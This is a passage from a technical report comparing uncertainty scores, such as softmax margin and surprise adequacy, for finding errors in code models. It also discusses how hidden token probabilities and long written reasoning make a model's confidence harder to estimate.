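| Margin | 77 | 102 | 95 |
| Gini score | 71 | 103 | 95 |
| Entropy | 69 | 84 | 95 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 88 | 119 | 75 |
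| Mahalanobis surprise adequacy | 73 | 108 | 71 |
| No score, random sample | 41 | 80 | 77 |

Distance-based surprise adequacy found the most errors on two tasks but fewer than a random sample on the third. Margin and top probability ranked best across all strategies and budgets. The softmax scores are therefore the safer choice, as in the 2022 replication on images and film reviews, but surprise adequacy was far more competitive here than in that replication.

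The four softmax scores also differ on duplicate code, even though they must rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes. This is probably because the sampling uses the size of each score as well as the order. On technical debt, most of the models give each type of debt its own probability, and these need not sum to 1. A model that gives every type 0.02 is confident that the code has no debt, but the low top probability makes the input look very uncertain. Measuring how close each probability is to the decision threshold would work better for this task.

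Surprise adequacy did better when the goal was to estimate a model's overall accuracy, which requires a representative sample rather than a search for errors. Its computing time was also less of an objection than in the 2022 experiments. For every 1,000 inputs, running the model took a median of 142 seconds, computing surprise adequacy took 3 seconds, and computing the softmax scores took less than 0.01 seconds. Large training sets could still make surprise adequacy slow to compute. The study did not cover code generation, where one wrong token can break a program and many different programs can be correct.

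### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

Some providers do not release token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not expose them, so users can estimate uncertainty only by comparing samples or asking the model how confident it is. In a limited test, scores from these methods again became less reliable when questions were ambiguous or had several valid answers.

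Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a calculation lead to 12 and the other half to 15. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has already reached one number, so that number may have a probability of 0.99 whether it is 12 or 15. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model follows. The probability of the whole text reflects this uncertainty, but it also reflects hundreds of wording choices that don't affect the answer.

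Sampling several complete attempts would show the split between 12 and 15, but each sample takes as much compute as a full answer. Ou and colleagues tested models with and without written reasoning, and found that how well the methods worked depended on both this setting and the task. A ranking of scores from short trivia answers may therefore not hold for a model that writes out its reasoning.
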